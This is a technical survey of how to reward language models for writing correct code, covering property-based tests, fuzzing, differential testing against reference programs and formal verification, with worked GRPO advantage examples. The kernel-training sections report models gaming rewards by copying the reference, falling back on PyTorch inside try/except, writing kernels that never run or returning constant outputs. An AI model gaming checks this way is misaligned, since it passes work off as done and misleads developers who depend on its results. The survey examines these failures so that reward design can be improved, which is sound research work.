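Few training runs reward programs for satisfying properties, and most evidence about them is indirect. The closest example is *Option-GRPO* (Kadam, 2026), which trained Qwen3-32B to use 12 Python libraries it had little knowledge of. An algorithm generated 7,484 property tests from the libraries' source code, mainly from annotations that give the types of each function's inputs and outputs. The tests check, for example, that a result has the right type and a plausible size, and that repeating a call gives the same result.

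Kadam trained the model separately on each library for 30,000 steps, with 16 programs per group. The reward was 0.1 for a program that was valid Python but could not import what it needed, 0.3 if it crashed while running, 0.5 if it ran but returned nothing, 0.7 if its output had the right type and 1 if it passed the property tests. Ordinary GRPO with this reward raised the share of programs passing the property tests from 28.5% to 52.7%. A fuller method, which also taught the model reusable sequences of calls and rewarded concise code, reached 61.4%.

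Many of these properties are weak. One example filters a table of the values 1, 2 and 3 to keep those above 1, then checks that the result has at most three rows. The correct result has two rows, but a program that skipped the filtering would also pass.

Kadam therefore compared the programs' outputs with those of reference solutions. Of the programs that passed the property tests, 91.2% also matched the reference. The match rate was 95.4% for tasks that need a single call and 76.6% for complete programs, so the properties were least reliable on the tasks most like real work.

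The model still learned mostly the right thing from training. On 132 tasks taken from the libraries' own tutorials and scored against reference outputs, the untrained model succeeded 21.4% of the time and the one trained with ordinary GRPO succeeded 43.6% of the time, a gain of 22.2 points. The gain on Kadam's own tasks and property tests was 24.2 points. The experiment doesn't show whether properties make a better reward than example tests, because no run used example tests on the same tasks.

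Other researchers have used properties to reward answers instead of programs. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 400 types of automatically generated problems. For a Sudoku, the reward program checks the answer against the rules instead of a stored solution, so it can accept any valid answer when there are several. The model's average score on six reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.37 points, while continuing its original training raised it by 0.49 points with more than three times the computing power. The gain can't be attributed entirely to properties, because for some problem types, including sorting, the reward program compares the answer with the output of a program that solves the problem.

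### Scoring all the properties or a fraction of them

With several properties, a developer can reward a program only if it satisfies all of them, or give it a fraction of the reward for each one it satisfies. Fractional rewards still rank the programs in a group when none satisfies every property, a case where an all-or-nothing reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from.

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used example tests to compare an all-or-nothing reward with a reward for the fraction of tests passed. They found no reliable benefit from the fractional reward. Trained with GRPO, Qwen3-4B solved 46.4% of held-out problems with the all-or-nothing reward and 44.2% with the fractional one. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 40.6% and 40.9%, respectively. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help the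 DeepSeek model, and neither did starting with the fractional reward and switching to all-or-nothing later.

A program can pass most tests without being close to correct. In one problem, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, more than a program with a better approach but a logical error. Li and colleagues had a language model label wrong programs as either nearly right or fundamentally misguided. In 36.5% of the 318 tasks that had both kinds, the best-scoring misguided program passed more tests than the best-scoring nearly right one.

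Trivial properties can make this worse. Suppose a sorting program earns a fifth of the reward for each of these properties that holds on every generated input:

- the result is a list;
- running the program twice gives the same result;
- the result is no longer than the input;
- the result is in order;
- the result has the same elements as the input, with the same counts.

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the first four properties and scores 0.8. A program that sorts every non-empty list correctly but crashes on an empty one fails all five properties on that input and scores 0, though one more line would fix it. The table gives the GRPO advantages for a group of eight such programs.

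| Program | Number in group | Fractional score | Advantage with fractions | Advantage with all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sort | 1 | 1.0 | +1.15 | +2.65 |
| Always returns an empty list | 4 | 0.8 | +0.67 | −0.38 |
| Sorts, but crashes on an empty list | 3 | 0 | −1.28 | −0.38 |

Fractional rewards reinforce the programs that return an empty list. The four such programs have a combined advantage of 2.67, more than twice that of the correct sort. If the group had no correct sort, an all-or-nothing reward would produce no update, but fractional rewards would still push the model towards returning an empty list.

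Trivial properties do no harm in GRPO if every program satisfies them. Suppose there are m properties, all the programs in a group satisfy t of them, and program i also satisfies u_i of the others. Its score is (t + u_i)/m, and its advantage is

A_i = (u_i − mean(u)) / std(u)

Trivial properties have no effect when every program in the group passes them, because subtracting the group's mean removes t and dividing by the standard deviation removes m. They matter when some programs fail them, and a program that fails a trivial property has usually crashed. In practice, trivial properties therefore reward running without errors, which is easiest to achieve with a program that does nothing.

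Kadam's results are more favourable to partial credit. The success rate was 34.2% with an all-or-nothing reward and 61.4% with the full reward. The full reward also included terms for concise code and for agreement among the model's answers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit. But ordinary GRPO, which had partial credit without those terms, reached 52.7%. Partial credit probably helped because importing an unfamiliar library and calling functions that exist in it are real steps towards a working program. The number of trivial properties a sorting program satisfies doesn't measure progress in the same way.

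With an all-or-nothing reward, a single property that is too strong makes every correct program fail. This is a serious risk when models write the properties. In an early study, *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (Vikram, Lemieux and colleagues, 2023), the best model wrote correct tests for only 21% of the properties that could be drawn from documentation.

Even when every property is correct, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass, because a program that breaks a property is certainly wrong, while one that satisfies several weak properties may still be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method designed around this difference. The method makes failing answers less likely and never directly reinforces passing ones. It also weakens the update when few answers in a group pass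 and skips the group when none do.

They tested the method on logic puzzles with a check that covered only an answer's format and permitted values. Before training, 73.0% of a 4-billion-parameter model's answers that passed this check were wrong, as were 77.5% of an 8-billion-parameter model's. GRPO with this reward still raised the share of puzzles that the smaller model solved at least once in 16 attempts from 71.3% to 74.4%. The new method, which trains only on failures, raised it to 79.4%. For the larger model, the share rose from 56.3% to 60.6% with GRPO and to 66.3% with the new method. The new method also beat GRPO on three sets of programming problems where public tests determined the reward. These gains may be smaller for someone who runs the model once, because counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds favours methods that keep a model's answers varied.

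## Model-written properties tested on real Python libraries

A program that breaks a property is certainly wrong only if the property is right. Training would need properties for thousands of tasks, too many for people to write by hand, so models would have to write them, and a developer using them as a reward has to know how often they are wrong. Established software libraries are a good place to test this, because when a model's property fails on one, either the library has a bug or the property is wrong, and the library's maintainers can usually tell which.

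### An agent that looks for bugs

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent that writes properties for Python code and tests them with Hypothesis. The agent is a long prompt for Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude models run commands and edit files. It works through a module in six steps.

1. It reads the source code, the type hints and the docstrings, which are descriptions that programmers write inside functions.
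2. It reads the code that calls each function, to learn what inputs the function normally receives.
3. It proposes properties. The prompt lists common patterns, such as round trips, and allows only properties that the code explicitly claims to have.
4. It writes Hypothesis tests for the most promising properties and runs them.
5. It reviews the results. After a failure, it checks whether it can reproduce the problem, whether real callers could supply that input, and whether the code claims the property at all. If it decides the failure is a false alarm, it changes the test and tries again. After a pass, it checks whether the test does anything meaningful.
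6. It writes a bug report for each failure it still considers genuine, with a patch if the fix is easy.

The team ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 packages, which produced 984 bug reports for about $5,500. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the reports and judged 56% to be valid bugs (uncertainty range 42% to 70%) and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. They drew the 50 from the 80% of reports that a model ranked highest, so the share of valid reports among all 984 is probably lower. The share was much higher among the 21 reports that Opus 4.1 gave full marks under a later, stricter scoring scheme, of which 18 were valid and 17 were worth reporting.

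Three of the bugs show the kind of property involved:

- NumPy's `wald` function draws random numbers from a distribution that has only positive values. The agent tested that no sample is negative, and some were when the mean was 100 million.
- `slice_dictionary`, in a toolkit for Amazon's cloud, splits a dictionary into chunks. The agent tested that joining the chunks gives back the original, but the function returned the first chunk over and over.
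- `item_hash`, in another Amazon tool, computes a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The agent tested that different lists have different fingerprints, but every list had the same one.

The maintainers accepted fixes for the first two. For NumPy, the agent had suggested replacing negative samples with zero, which satisfies the property but leaves the calculation wrong. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues explain in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* that they traced the fault to a numerically unstable formula and rewrote it, reducing the relative error by nearly ten orders of magnitude. If the property were used as a reward, both patches would receive the same reward.

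### False properties, trivial properties and poor generators

The agent also reported a bug in python-dateutil, a library for handling dates. The library's `easter` function calculates the date of Easter by a Western, an Orthodox or a Julian method. Slightly simplified, the agent's test ran these lines for all three methods on years from 1583 to 4099:

```
try:
    day = easter(year, method)
    assert day.month in [3, 4]
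    assert day.weekday() == 6    # Sunday
except Exception:
    pass
```

Both assertions are false. For the year 2480, the Julian method returns 19 April, which is a Friday in the modern calendar. The maintainers replied that this is intended, because the calendars differ. The Orthodox method returns the same day as a modern calendar date, 5 May. That fails the check on the month, but Orthodox Easter can fall in May, as it did in 2024.

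If these assertions, without the `try` block around them, were the reward for writing `easter`, GRPO would reinforce a wrong program over correct ones. Correct programs would fail, while a program that ignored the requested method and always returned the Western date would pass, because Western Easter is always a Sunday in March or April.

With the `try` block, the test is trivial instead. A failed assertion in Python raises an exception, and the last two lines ignore every exception, so the test can't fail. A program that returned a random date, or crashed, would earn the full reward. In another run, the agent noticed that it had made this mistake in a test that passed. After it removed the block, the test exposed a bug.

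The property for `item_hash` has a less obvious fault. The original code had a faulty step for sorting a list's items before computing the fingerprint, evidently so that their order would not matter, and the agent's patch fixes the sorting. With the patch, [1, 2] and [2, 1] have the same fingerprint, which the property forbids. If the test happened to generate such a pair, the repaired function would fail it.

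Even a correct property is useless if the generator never produces an input that breaks it. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, give the example of a sorting function that drops repeated elements. Suppose a developer tests it like this:

```
@given(st.lists(st.integers(), unique=True))
def test(xs):
    ys = qsort(xs)
    assert is_sorted(ys) and same_multiset(xs, ys)
```

The assertion is the complete property for sorting, but `unique=True` restricts Hypothesis to lists without repeats. The faulty function sorts all of those correctly, so it would receive the same reward as a correct sort. A wide range of values can have nearly the same effect. If a generator draws ten whole numbers uniformly from a billion possible values, only about one list in 22 million contains a repeat, compared with 99.96% of lists when it draws from 0 to 9.

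Running more inputs rarely makes up for a poor generator. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) cites a study of 40 Python projects in which property tests found 96% of the faults they ever caught within the first 350 inputs.

A developer can detect trivial properties and poor generators by running the test on deliberately faulty programs. In an early study of model-written properties, Vikram, Sunshine and their colleagues had a model write faulty versions of a function that break a given property, then counted how many the test caught. *Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing generators, also scores them by the planted bugs they expose, because tests that run more of the code don't always find more bugs. To detect a false property, the developer needs a correct program to try it on, and may not have one for a new task.

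### How many planted bugs models find

PBT-Bench applies the same idea on a larger scale. Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and grouped them into 100 problems. They chose bugs that the libraries' own tests miss and that ordinary random inputs rarely trigger. An agent receives the faulty library with its documentation and writes tests. It gets credit for a bug if at least one test fails on the faulty library and passes after the researchers fix only that bug.

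Each model received two prompts. One asked for a test that fails because of a bug, without mentioning Hypothesis or property-based testing. The other told the model to use Hypothesis and cover everything in the documentation. The table shows the share of bugs each model found, for four of the nine models.

| Model | Open-ended prompt | Property-testing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% |
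| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% |

With the second prompt, the other five models found between 54% and 72% of the bugs. Opus 4.8 did badly on the first prompt because it usually stopped after exposing one bug. It could evidently write the properties, since its score doubled when prompted for full coverage.

Most of the misses came from generators. Jing and colleagues sampled 160 misses from runs with the property-testing prompt. In 31%, the test filtered out the inputs that trigger the bug by using Hypothesis's `assume` function, which discards inputs that don't meet a condition. For example, one test for a bug in handling duplicate values began with `assume(val1 != val2)`. In another 31%, the generator's range of values was wrong. Only 21% came from a wrong assertion. Bugs that need unusual inputs produce more misses of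 the first two kinds, so the proportions may not hold for ordinary bugs.

These scores probably overstate how well the tests would work as a reward. A false property fails both before and after the repair, so it earns neither credit nor a penalty, and a model could find 83% of the bugs with tests that also reject many correct programs. Another problem is that the documentation sometimes reveals the planted bugs, as Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Spec-Driven PBT*. When they replaced it with material from the libraries' websites, Claude Opus 5 still found 85% of the bugs with an adapted version of the agent from Maaz and colleagues and 88% with the paper's own method.

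### Failures on databases, compilers and new applications

In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested the agent beyond Python libraries, on ten programs from five fields, including the database PostgreSQL, the compilers GCC and Clang, and the machine-learning library PyTorch. They compared the agent with the older method from Vikram and Sunshine's study, which gives a model the documentation and doesn't run the tests it writes. Both methods used Claude Opus 5 and, separately, the cheaper GLM-5.3-Flash.

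With Opus 5, the agent wrote 2,352 tests for 300 features, and further runs of these tests produced 627 distinct failures. Two of the researchers classified 30 of the failures and found that 9 (30%) were real bugs, compared with 4 out of 30 (13%) for the older method. These samples are too small to establish that the agent is better. In both samples, most failures were caused by faulty tests, even though the agent had reviewed its tests beforehand.

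The bug reports sent to maintainers were much more reliable. In a larger search covering 742 features, a model filtered the failures, and the researchers read and reproduced each bug before reporting it. Maintainers have confirmed 109 of the 180 reported bugs and rejected 3, and the other 68 are awaiting an answer. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new, about one for every 11 features. Nobody knows how many bugs these programs contain, so the researchers can't calculate a detection rate like PBT-Bench's. A training loop would have to work with the raw failures, without this human review.

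The 30% figure is still too pessimistic for training. PostgreSQL and GCC are mature programs with few bugs left, so false alarms make up a large share of the failures. Programs a model writes during training are wrong much more often. Shukla and colleagues tested 25 web applications that coding agents had recently built, and an Opus 5 reviewer matched 379 of the 397 failing tests to an apparent bug. Two of the researchers checked 25 of these bugs by hand and judged them all genuine, though they doubted that four mattered in practice.

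For a reward, the more useful number is how often tests reject a correct program. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) measured this on small Python functions. When a model wrote example tests from a short task description, the tests rejected 33% of the correct programs. When the model also had a list of the rules the function must follow, the tests rejected none. The researchers also tried property-based tests, which caught 28 of 30 bugs but sometimes enforced requirements the model had made up.

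### Properties from code and from documentation

A model that takes its properties from existing code tends to treat the code's bugs as intended behaviour. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) reports that a model was worse at recognising correct assertions when the code next to them had a bug. In one case it rejected an assertion because the method was "expected" to return −2, the value the faulty code returned. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which writing tests from faulty code lowered the share of faults the tests caught from 25% to about 14%.

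Canedo describes an extreme form of this problem in an air traffic simulator. A test checked whether the oval path that a waiting aircraft flies was within 6% of its expected width. A fault that lowered the aircraft's speed made the path 24% too narrow, but the test passed because it calculated the expected width from the same wrong speed. After Canedo changed the test to take the speed from published flight procedures, it caught 8 more of the 46 faults planted in that part of the code.

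Documentation can reveal bugs when it contradicts the code. The manual for the database ArangoDB describes a function that replaces every occurrence of one string with another. The agent in the study by Naziri and colleagues compared this function with Python's own replace function and found that ArangoDB's version returned nothing for an empty string. The developers merged a fix the next day. But a contradiction doesn't establish whether the code or the documentation is wrong, as the dispute about Easter showed, and documentation can be out of date.

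Shukla and colleagues compared requirements documents and code as sources of properties, using 25 applications that a coding agent had built from such documents. One testing agent wrote properties from the document, then read the code and could add more. The other saw only the code. Both used Opus 5. The first found 126 apparent bugs with 566 tests, and the second found 113 with 1,384. The difference in bug counts could be chance, but both agents found only 70 of the 169 distinct bugs. The first alone found 56, and the second alone found 43.

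One bug that both found was in a chat application. The requirements let a member with the right permission remove another member of equal rank. The server allowed this, but the code that decides whether to show the remove button did not. The agent that saw only the code tested whether the two agreed, and when they didn't, it proposed changing the server to match the faulty button code. Its test would have passed after that change, so using the test as a reward would give full credit to a program that gets the rule wrong in both places.

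The code is still a useful source of properties. In a stricter comparison, where each agent had to take all its properties from one source, properties from the requirements document exposed 78 bugs and properties from the code exposed 117, with only 37 in common. Properties from the code were especially good at finding malformed inputs that crash a program, which requirements documents rarely discuss.

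In training, where the properties come from often depends on the task. If a model has to write a new program, there is no earlier code to derive properties from, so they have to come from the task description, as they do in the Property-Generated Solver. If the task is to change an existing program, properties derived from the current code may reward the model for preserving its bugs.

### Which behaviour offers good properties

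The strongest property to test is usually that a program agrees with a simpler version of it, because this checks the whole answer. To test cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule, the agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the rules in the manual and compared its timetables with cronie's. Tests of machine-learning libraries often compare results with NumPy. As with the ball-passing game, this method depends on a simpler version being easy to write.

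Round-trip properties are easy to state and don't need a second implementation to compare against, but errors can cancel out. One test in PBT-Bench read a calendar file back with the same faulty parser that had produced its contents. If a round trip were the reward for writing a compression program, a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would pass, unless another property required the output to be smaller.

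Almost any function has invariants, which are conditions on a single output. Invariants were the main check in nearly half of the tests that Naziri and colleagues classified, and round trips in only 3.5%. Many invariants are as weak as the one for NumPy's random numbers. Relations between two runs can be useful when more than one answer is correct. For instance, a language model may answer a question in many ways, but its answer shouldn't depend on which other users' requests the server is handling at the same time.

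Other behaviour is hard to describe with properties. Jing and colleagues excluded bugs in how an interface looks, bugs that depend on a database's state or the order of network messages, and type errors that break no documented rule. Naziri and colleagues had trouble testing behaviour that a program doesn't show. For example, cronie's manual explains which lines of a schedule are settings and which are jobs, but the program doesn't report how it has read a line. The agent got around this by writing 1,000 settings, the most that cronie allows, and then adding the line it wanted to test. If cronie reported an error, it had read the line as another setting.

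Some of these limits depend on how much of the system a test can run. Shukla and colleagues let their agents start each application with its database. One agent, starting from a requirement that a code-hosting site must never lose a saved change, had several users save changes at the same moment. The site accepted every change but lost some of them. The agent that saw only the code missed this bug because that part of the code contained nothing about simultaneous changes.

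## Fuzzing and differential testing as judges of code

A false property can fail a correct program. Fuzzers don't need a property, because they look for behaviour that is wrong in almost any program. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi et al., 2025) gives crashes and memory corruption as examples of such behaviour.

### How coverage guides a fuzzer

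The simplest fuzzers feed a program random data, most of which it rejects in its first few lines. A coverage-guided fuzzer, such as AFL++, also records which parts of the program each input reaches. It starts with one or more sample inputs and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a saved input and mutates it, for example by changing a byte.
2. It runs the program on the result.
3. If the program crashes or exceeds a time limit, it reports the input.
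4. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, it saves the input for further mutation.

Suppose a bug appears only when the input is one particular sequence of eight bytes. There are 2^64 possible sequences, so random guessing would practically never find it. But if the program compares the bytes one at a time, in separate branches, each correct byte leads to new code, and the fuzzer saves that input. A mutation that sets a random byte to a random value gets the next byte right with probability 1/8 × 1/256, or once in 2,048 tries. Finding all eight takes about 16,000 tries if the fuzzer always mutates its latest find. If the program compares all eight bytes at once, a partly correct input doesn't reach new code, so the fuzzer doesn't save it, and this basic method does no better than guessing.

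Memory errors don't always cause a crash. A C program that reads past the end of an array may keep running with whatever data is there. Developers therefore often compile the program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops it when such an error occurs.

None of this can detect a wrong answer, so the sort that always returns an empty list would pass. The reward can even favour such programs, because a program that does less usually has less code and so fewer chances to crash. Suppose a model has to write an image decoder and earns a reward of 1 if the decoder runs through an hour of fuzzing without crashing. Of its eight attempts, six decode images but crash on some malformed file, one decodes images and never crashes, and one ignores the file and returns a blank image. GRPO gives the last two an advantage of +1.73 each and the other six −0.58.

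In some tasks, correct code should crash on certain inputs. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) tests models that reconstruct C source code from compiled programs. It runs the original and the reconstruction on the same fuzzed inputs. For functions with known security flaws, the reconstruction fails if it doesn't crash where the original does, since it no longer has the flaw.

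### A trusted program as the oracle

That test can detect wrong answers because the original program gives the right answer for every input. Developers have such a program whenever they translate code into another language, reorganise it or make it faster. They don't have to write a specification, and a fuzzer can generate as many inputs as time allows.

*DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) automates the comparison for Python and Java. A fuzzer produces raw bytes, so a language model first writes a generator that turns bytes into valid inputs. For binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list, the generator produces a sorted list without repeats and a target that may or may not be in it. The tool tries the generator on 100 random byte sequences and asks the model to repair it if anything fails. It then fuzzes both programs together, using coverage from both, until it has tried 1,000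 different inputs or a minute has passed. The score is the fraction of inputs on which the programs agree.

Dristi and Dwyer tested this on 500 pairs of programs. The tool detected 92% of the independently written programs that behaved differently from the reference, while three language models that judged the pairs by reading them detected 82%, 75% and 51%. Every difference the tool reports is real, because it comes from running both programs on the same input. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) found that between 19% and 35% of each model's refactorings changed what the code did, and that existing test suites missed many of these changes.

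Two functions can agree on 1,000 inputs and still differ on others. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) requires a machine-checked proof that the faster function is equivalent to the original. The original serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate one.

### Training against a reference program

Several teams have used agreement with a reference as a reward for writing GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic in AI systems. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, gave GPT-5 programs written with the PyTorch library and trained it to rewrite them as fast kernels in a language called Triton. The grader runs both versions on randomly sampled inputs. A kernel earns 0 if any number in its output differs from the reference by 0.001 or more. Otherwise its reward is

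R = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − 0.8))

where s is its speed relative to code from PyTorch's own compiler. A correct kernel earns 0.43 at half the compiler's speed, 0.55 at the same speed and 0.77 at twice the speed.

Training raised the share of correct kernels on 264 test problems from 43.7% to 77.0%. The share that ran faster than the compiler's code rose only from 14.8% to 21.8%, and the average correct kernel still ran at 0.81 times the speed of that code. Tehrani and colleagues attribute this partly to the reward, which gives a lot of credit for correctness alone.

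These inputs are random, without coverage guidance. The number of inputs varies widely between projects. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025), which trains a model to design circuits, compares each design with a reference on 100 sequences of 1,000 random inputs. *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had the original C program as an oracle but used only five inputs per function, written by a model. If a bug affects one input in ten, five random inputs miss it 59% of the time.

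A reference program also creates an easy way to cheat, because a copy of it always agrees with it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, train on the reward

R = C + C · min(s, 3)

where C is 1 for a correct kernel and 0 otherwise, and s is its speed relative to the reference. A copy runs at the same speed as the reference, so it earns 2 out of a possible 4. In an earlier project, *Kevin* (2025), a model did exactly this, and the developers responded by giving 0 to any program that used certain PyTorch modules. They also gave 0 to any program containing the words `try` or `except`, because the model had wrapped a faulty kernel in code that fell back on PyTorch. This rule is too strong, since a correct kernel could contain those words.

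Models also wrote kernels and never called them. Comparing outputs can't show whether the model's own code did the computation, so Liu and colleagues record which kernels run and reject a program that runs none. With this check and extra rounds of revision after training, 31.6% of their 14-billion-parameter model's kernels on one set of problems were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference, compared with 28.6% for GPT-5. But a program can pass the check by running a kernel that only adds zero to each number and leaving the real computation to PyTorch. Tehrani and colleagues also saw this, and used GPT-5 as a judge to catch it.

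The tolerance of 0.001 may be another gap. Some tolerance is necessary because of rounding. But if the task is to turn 10,000 similar numbers into fractions that add up to 1, each fraction is about 0.0001, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes. Tehrani and colleagues removed test problems that a program could solve by filling the output with a constant.

As with properties taken from existing code, a bug in the reference becomes part of the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* reduces this risk by using many references. It adds about 430,000 generated correctness tests to programming competition problems, keeping only inputs for which human-written solutions produce the same output.

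### Choosing among untrusted programs

When a model writes something new, there may be no trusted version at all. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, a different team from the one behind the Property-Generated Solver, compare the model's own attempts with each other. Their system, DiffCodeGen, selects one answer from several and doesn't train the model:

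1. The model writes 18 programs for the same task.
2. A coverage-guided fuzzer runs on one of them for a minute and saves the inputs that reach new code.
3. The system runs all 18 programs on those inputs. The distance between two programs is the fraction of inputs on which their results differ.
4. Starting with each program in its own group, the system repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance until two groups remain.
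5. It returns the program in the larger group with the smallest total distance to the rest of that group.

The table shows the share of problems solved on two releases of LiveCodeBench.

| Model | Release 2, one attempt | Release 2, DiffCodeGen | Release 5, one attempt | Release 5, DiffCodeGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 47.4% | 54.4% | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.6% | 73.2% | 59.8% | 65.5% |
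| GPT-5 nano | 88.5% | 91.2% | 82.5% | 87.1% |

Across all models and ways of producing varied attempts, the gains ranged from 0.5 to 13.5 points. With GPT-4o mini, the method took 22 minutes, compared with 9.9 hours for an alternative in which a model writes inputs to distinguish the programs.

Most of the gain seems to come from preferring typical behaviour. For GPT-4.1 nano on release 2, choosing the most central of all 18 programs, without grouping them, already scored 53.4%. Typical behaviour is a weaker guide when the model is often wrong. On release 5, having GPT-4.1 mini rate GPT-4.1 nano's programs instead raised the score from 46.4% to 50.9%, but this made almost no difference for the two stronger models' programs. Part of that gain may come from the judge being a better programmer than the model it judged.

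The method can fail when most of the programs share an error, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the task is to identify leap years, which are the years divisible by 4, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. A model writes eight programs, and the saved inputs are 1800, 1900, 2000, 2100 and six years that are not multiples of 100. All eight agree on those six.

| Rule in the program | Programs | 1800, 1900, 2100 | 2000 | Advantage if the larger group earns 1 |
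|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 4 | 5 | leap | leap | +0.77 |
| Correct rule | 2 | not leap | leap | −1.29 |
| Divisible by 4 but not by 100 | 1 | not leap | not leap | −1.29 |

The correct programs differ from the five simple ones on 3 of the 10 inputs, a distance of 0.3. They differ from the last program only on the year 2000, a distance of 0.1, so the system groups those three together. The five simple programs form the larger group, and the system returns one of them, which gives the wrong answer for 1900. If a developer used the same rule as a training reward, as the last column shows, GRPO would make the shared error more likely and push the model away from the correct rule.

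The inputs could also fail to reveal the disagreement. The program `return year % 4 == 0` has no branches, so after one run, the year 1900 would not reach any new code that would make the fuzzer save it. If the system fuzzed that program, all eight programs might agree on every saved input. Fuzzing a correct program with a separate branch for century years would work better, but the system can't identify that program in advance.

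### How often programs share errors

Even programs from different models share errors more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used coding agents to repeat a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers had independently implemented the same missile-defence specification. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages. The researchers then ran a million random inputs through the 48 programs that had passed an initial test. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

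Majority voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 of the million inputs on average, while a vote among three programs failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed. But every program had already passed 200 tests against a trusted reference, so errors were rare before any voting. A vote among a model's attempts at a hard training task has no such screening, and most of the attempts may be wrong.

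Valentin and colleagues show that disagreement between a model's programs puts a lower bound on their error rate, even without a reference. If two programs give different outputs where only one output is right, at least one program is wrong. So if a model's programs are wrong on a random input with probability E, two of them disagree with probability at most 2E. A disagreement rate of 20% therefore means an error rate of at least 10%. A disagreement rate of zero does not rule out errors, because all the programs may make the same mistake.

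In these experiments, ten sampled programs per task disagreed on 69% of the MBPP tasks where the model made errors, and on 66% of such tasks in HumanEval. On the remaining third or so, the programs mostly agreed on a wrong answer. Sampling 50 programs instead of ten raised the detection rate by only 8 points. Withholding a reward when programs disagree is therefore well justified, much more so than giving one when they agree.

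### Fuzzing the reward program

The reward program can have bugs too, and developers can fuzz it before training begins. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, fuzzed checkers for mathematics answers, short Python functions and tool calls, the structured commands that models send to other software. For each type, Ray wrote a deliberately faulty checker and a stricter one, then generated answers designed to exploit common mistakes in checkers. This is a form of differential testing, in which any answer that the faulty checker accepts and the stricter one rejects points to a gap in the faulty checker.

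The faulty checkers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict ones accepted none. Ray also added the stricter rules one at a time. The code checker accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs at first, 26 when it ignored printed text and checked only the value a function returned, and none after Ray added hidden tests.

Stricter checkers can also reject answers simply because they can't process them, so a false-positive rate means little without the number of answers the checker could process. Ray ran two existing mathematics checkers on 100 answers, 60 of them wrong. The first could process 90 of the 100 and accepted 10 of the wrong ones. The second accepted none of the wrong ones but could process only 76 of the 100. An existing checker for tool calls accepted none of 80 bad calls, but it couldn't process any of them.

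To see whether training would find the gaps, Ray had a simple learning algorithm choose among prepared answers. The algorithm's average reward reached 0.97 with the faulty mathematics checker, although the strict checker accepted only 17% of its answers. The experiment didn't train a language model, and Ray had planted the bugs, so these rates don't show how common such bugs are in real reward programs.

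The zeros for the strict checkers are also less impressive than they look, because Ray designed the test answers around the mistakes that the strict checkers correct. Two checkers with the same bug will agree, just as the five leap-year programs did. Test answers from other sources can help. For a kernel reward, developers could start with the tricks models have already used, such as copying the reference or writing a kernel that never runs.

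## Propose, Solve, Verify: training on programs proved correct in Verus

A verifier needs neither test inputs nor a trusted second program, because it checks a proof that covers every permitted input. But training a model on the verifier's results requires many formal specifications, and few exist. Fewer than ten public repositories used Verus, which verifies Rust programs, when Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck published *AlphaVerus* (2024).

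Wilf and colleagues get around the shortage by having a model write the specifications as well as the programs. Their method, Propose, Solve, Verify, is a form of self-play, in which a system learns from problems or opponents that it generates. Self-play works well in board games, where the rules determine who has won. Wilf and colleagues argue that example tests are too unreliable to judge code in this way, because a wrong program that passes goes into the training data, and its errors can spread to later rounds.

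### Translating a first set of programs

The method still needs some specifications to start from. They come from AlphaVerus, which uses a language model to translate verified programs into Verus from Dafny, an older language with more examples. AlphaVerus doesn't change the model's weights. It works in three stages:

1. The model writes several translations of a Dafny program.
2. If none of them verifies, the model revises those with valid syntax, using Verus's error messages.
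3. A critique stage discards translations that verify for the wrong reasons.

Successful translations then become examples in the model's prompt. To decide which failed translation to revise next, AlphaVerus gives each one the score

s = (v − α·e − β·w) / (v + u)

where v is the number of functions that verify, u is the number that don't, e and w count errors and warnings, and α and β set the penalties for them. A translation with more verified functions and fewer errors is more likely to get another revision.

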